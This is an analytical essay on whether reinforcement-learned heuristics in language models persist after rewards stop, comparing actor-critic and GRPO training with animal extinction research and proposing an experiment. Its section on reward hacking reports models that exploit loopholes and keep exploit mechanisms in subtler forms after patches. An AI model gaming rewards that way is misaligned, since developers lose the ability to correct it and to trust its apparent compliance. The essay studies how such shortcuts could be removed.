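One common family of training methods divides learning between a critic and an actor. The critic estimates how much reward to expect in each situation and calculates the prediction error. The actor holds a preference for each action and chooses among them. *The NK1 antagonist L-733,060 facilitates sequence learning* uses this design to model how rats learn to press two levers in the right order. PPO, a widely used algorithm for training language models, also has a learned critic (Mroueh, 2025, *Reinforcement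 Learning with Verifiable Rewards*).

Suppose a heuristic earns a reward of 1 on a fraction p of its uses and nothing on the rest. The critic's estimate V starts at zero and follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of a. The average error is p on the first use, p(1 − a) on the second, p(1 − a)² on the third, and so on. Over long training, these errors add up to p/a, and once V reaches p, further training adds nothing to this total on average.

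In extinction the reward is always zero and V starts at p. The average errors are −p, −p(1 − a), −p(1 − a)² and so on, which add up to −p/a. If the actor changes its preference by b times each error, its preference for the heuristic rises by bp/a in training and falls by the same amount in extinction. The table shows this for a = 0.1 and b = 1.

| Share of uses rewarded in training | Preference after training | After 10 unrewarded uses | After 20 unrewarded uses |
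|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.7 | 0.24 |

The reliable heuristic stays five times as strong as the one rewarded only sometimes, because both lose 10% of their remaining strength at each use. The actor's preference is always b/a times the critic's estimate, so the two rise and fall together. As in the Rescorla-Wagner model, sparse reward gives no extra durability.

The calculation assumes that the system uses the heuristic whenever the situation arises, and that the critic has a separate estimate for that situation. In a real neural network, learning about one situation also changes the estimates for others, so the gains and losses won't cancel exactly. But the rule itself doesn't favour a heuristic that pays off only sometimes.

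Two practical details could make a heuristic last much longer, regardless of how often it was rewarded when the system used it. If the developers begin the later training with a new critic whose estimates are all zero, a heuristic that earns no reward produces no prediction error, so the actor's preference for it doesn't change. A heuristic for a rare situation will also survive many rounds of later training because the system seldom uses it, just as a rat takes longer to lose interest in a buzzer that it seldom hears.

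### Comparing answers within a group

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, has no critic. It suits tasks in which a program can mark each answer right or wrong. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update makes that answer more or less likely.

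Mroueh shows that if a fraction p of the answers succeed, each success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)).

| Share of answers that succeed, p | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +3 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | +0.33 | −3 |

A success at p = 0.1 gets nine times the weight of a success at p = 0.9, but the failures in the same group offset that weight. In a group of ten answers with one success, the success gets +3 and the nine failures together get −3. If all ten answers used the same heuristic, the pushes for and against it roughly cancel. The algorithm strengthens a heuristic only if the answers that use it do better than the answers that don't, so the extra weight on rare successes doesn't by itself support the conjecture.

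The extra weight is also limited. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) proves that, on average, GRPO moves the model in the direction that raises its chance of success, multiplied by a factor that depends on p. With groups of 16, this factor is always between about 1.9 and 3.9, so the weighting can at most roughly double the speed of learning on some prompts. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups that are nearly all right as well as those nearly all wrong. It also reports that the choice mattered little when a billion-parameter model trained for 80 steps on school mathematics problems.

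During training, GRPO favours the reliable heuristic. Suppose a model uses a heuristic in 90% of its answers to some kind of prompt, and its other approach never works. If the heuristic always works, the success rate p is 0.9, so answers that use it get an advantage of +0.33 and the others get −3, a gap of about 3.3. If it works one time in five, p is 0.18. Answers that use it then get about +0.05 on average and the others get −0.47, a gap of about 0.5. The reliable heuristic therefore displaces the alternative about six times as fast as the unreliable one does at this stage.

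If the rewards stop altogether, every answer in the group fails, every reward equals the average, and the reward part of the update is zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls this a silent group. *DAPO* (2025) describes a modified version of GRPO that discards such groups and draws other prompts until the batch is full of groups with mixed results. In either case, the model keeps using the heuristic because no other answer has done better, whereas a rat whose rewards stopped would eventually stop pressing.

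The heuristic may still weaken, because GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the model as it was before this training. When no reward opposes the penalty, it pulls the model back toward the reference. Mroueh's equations imply that the best policy is then the reference model itself, whatever the earlier pattern of reward. A developer can also score each answer against a fixed standard instead of the group's average, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* notes. If every answer in a group failed, training would then make those answers less likely, which is closer to extinction in animals.

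Without such changes, GRPO unlearns a heuristic only where the model tries an alternative that earns more reward. The table assumes that the heuristic has stopped working, the alternative always works, and each group has 16 answers.

| Share of answers that use the heuristic | Chance that a group includes at least one alternative |
|---|---|
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 1.6% |

A heuristic that has almost completely replaced its alternatives can survive for a very long time. A reliable heuristic replaces them faster than one that works only sometimes, so it should be harder to remove after equal amounts of training, which is the opposite of what the conjecture predicts.

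The modified version of GRPO changes how fast this happens. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, it lets unlikely but successful wording gain probability faster, which should help a rare alternative recover. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) shows that when successes are rare, discarding the silent groups amplifies the penalties for failure far more than the rewards for success. The model then mostly learns to avoid the failures it has produced and does little to strengthen the rare answer that worked. A heuristic that is no longer rewarded would presumably decline, but the model might replace it with some other failure.

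The input check shows another way for a heuristic to last. If the check carries no penalty and the model adds it to every program, the algorithm has no program without it in any group to compare against, so the check stays long after it has stopped catching errors. The same would be true of a check that used to catch an error every time.

### Systems that keep track of their rewards

Neither algorithm estimates whether its reward schedule has changed. But a system can learn to do this if it has a memory and has trained on tasks in which rewards sometimes stop. It might then give up on a reliable source after one or two failures and on an unreliable source after dozens, for the same reason as the imaginary rat that weighed the odds of a change. It could do this within a single game or conversation, with its weights fixed.

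Such a system would show the partial reinforcement extinction effect, but its persistence would also depend on the tasks it was trained on. If rewards had never stopped permanently in any of those tasks, nothing in training would have taught it to give up.

Simulations of animal learning support this idea. *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (2022) simulated animals that infer the hidden causes of what they experience. After learning that a tone came with a shock, they heard the tone 24 more times, with five shocks at random during the first 15 tones and none during the last nine. Across 100 simulated experiments, the occasional shocks made the animals more likely to infer that a single cause explained both the initial learning and the later tones.

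*Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* tested a similar idea in real rats. Shocks taught all the rats to fear a tone, which they then heard 24 more times. During these 24 tones, one group received no shocks, another received five at increasing intervals, and a third received five at decreasing intervals. No group received shocks with the last nine tones. The figures are the share of the tone that the rats spent frozen with fear in the final tests, which used separate sets of rats.

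| Shocks during extinction | A month later | After two reminder shocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 54% |
| Five, further and further apart | 22% | 32% |
| Five, closer and closer together | 34% | 56% |

The rats whose shocks tapered off froze less than the others in both tests, although the third group received just as many shocks. If an AI system sorts its experience into situations in this way, stopping a reward abruptly might teach it a new rule for the new situation and leave the old heuristic able to return. Tapering the reward might change the heuristic itself. Nobody has shown that current training works like this, and the models that cheated in *Countdown-Code* are only a loose parallel, because their instructions specified their situation.

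Language models tend to continue patterns in their own earlier text, which poses a further problem for tests within one conversation. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studied how language models reacted to rare failures and compared this to how animals behave under unpredictable rewards. In one phase, a small Llama model's stated confidence gradually fell over a run of trials. In another phase, which mixed real trials with artificial ones, none of the three models showed this decline in any of 18 runs. The paper suggests that the Llama model may have been continuing a pattern of labels it had already written many times. Similarly, a model that has tried the same thing 50 times in a conversation might try it again because the text contains 50 examples, whether or not it expects a reward.

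### Training with random rewards

No published experiment seems to have trained some AI systems on sparse rewards and others on reliable ones, then stopped the rewards and compared how long the behaviour lasted. One of the two groups of experiments that come nearest uses rewards that carry no information. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) treats random reward as the standard example of a reward that doesn't match the truth. Each answer gets a 1 or a 0 regardless of its quality, so no heuristic earns more than any other.

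Training with random rewards unexpectedly raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 competition problems.

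The review describes three competing explanations:

- GRPO limits how far a single update can change the probability of an answer, and this limit, called clipping, may amplify habits that the model already has. In Qwen's case, the habit is reasoning in the style of computer code.
- The model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of them, whereas a Llama model could reconstruct 3.8%.
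- Stronger models may benefit more from random rewards. On this view, the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and some models outside the Qwen family improve too.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds a result that none of these explanations fully covers. Two saved versions of an OLMo-2 model were trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed. The quality of the answers can't explain the difference, so something about the versions themselves must have mattered.

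These experiments suggest that a habit can grow under rewards that have nothing to do with it. If a sparsely rewarded heuristic turned out to be persistent, it might be because the model already tended to use it, not because its rewards were sparse. But the experimenters measured what the models learned while the rewards were still coming, so the results provide little evidence about extinction.

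### Do rewarded shortcuts survive later training?

The other group of experiments studies reward hacking, in which a system earns the reward without doing what its developers wanted. A hack is a heuristic that developers want to extinguish, so whether it persists matters in practice.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulated a society that keeps closing loopholes in its rules while a language model looks for new ones. The experimenters extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five environments. In most of them, the model got its best scores early but kept accumulating loopholes to the end. Many patches blocked the visible form of an exploit but not the mechanism behind it, so the model could comply with the patch and still use the mechanism. Later outputs with low scores often used the same mechanism in a subtler form.

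An exploit that survives a patch has not been through extinction, because some version of it still earns a reward. The low-scoring outputs come closer to extinction, since the mechanism persisted there although it earned less. But the experiment did not compare exploits that had earned rewards reliably with exploits that had earned them only occasionally, and earning a lower score is different from earning a full score less often.

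Models also vary in how easily they acquire a hack. *Checking the Checkers* mentions a Llama model that resisted reward hacking even after the experimenters primed it, while Qwen models of similar size did not. Before trying to remove shortcuts, a study of persistence would have to ensure that its models had learned them equally well.

At least one experiment has applied a design from animal psychology to language models. Edward Tolman argued that animals learn about their surroundings without reward and show what they learned once a reward appears. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) had language models explore without reward before training them with reward, on two kinds of task. These models improved more than models that were rewarded throughout. In extinction the rewarded period comes first, and a similar experiment could use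 that order.

### How to test the conjecture

An experimenter could test this by training a small language model on an arbitrary heuristic, such as starting an answer with a particular kind of check when the prompt has a blue label. The reward would depend only on the label and the check, so the experimenter could set the payoff exactly. In some runs the check would earn a reward every time, and in others on a random 20% of its uses.

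The reliable runs could have 1,000 uses of the check and the sparse runs 5,000, so that both earned about 1,000 rewards. A third set of runs with 5,000 uses and 5,000 rewards would show whether the extra practice made a difference. The goal-box experiments never solved this problem, which is easier to solve here because computer runs are cheap.

The groups should also start extinction equally likely to use the check, say on 90% of blue-label prompts. The experimenter could arrange this by adjusting each group's learning rate during training, then using the same rate for all groups in extinction. This would match the groups on both rewards and starting performance, which is much harder to do with rats.

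The experimenter could then make identical copies of each trained model and put them through different kinds of extinction:

| What happens in extinction | What the calculations predict |
|---|---|
| GRPO training; no answer earns a reward | No decline, apart from the pull of the reference model |
| GRPO training; only answers without the check earn a reward | Equal decline after sparse and reliable reward |
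| Actor-critic training with the original critic; no answer earns a reward | Equal proportional loss of preference at each use |
| Fixed weights; the model can see its recent results | Slower decline after sparse reward, if the model has learned to infer its schedule |

In the last condition, the model would need to receive a series of rewarded or partly rewarded answers before the rewards stopped. A control model could receive the same number of checks without the results, which would show how much of the persistence came from copying the earlier text.

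The second condition is the most informative about later training. Both sets of models start at 90%, so their groups of answers contain the alternative equally often and the advantages are the same. If the check still lasted longer after sparse reward, that would be the first direct evidence for the conjecture, because it would mean the two kinds of training had left a difference in the weights that did not show in starting performance.

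Each condition would need many runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's chance events. In one condition of *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, changing only the seed between two runs changed the result by a factor of seven. In half of the runs, a single model should learn both heuristics, with a blue label for one and a green label for the other, because real systems learn their heuristics together.
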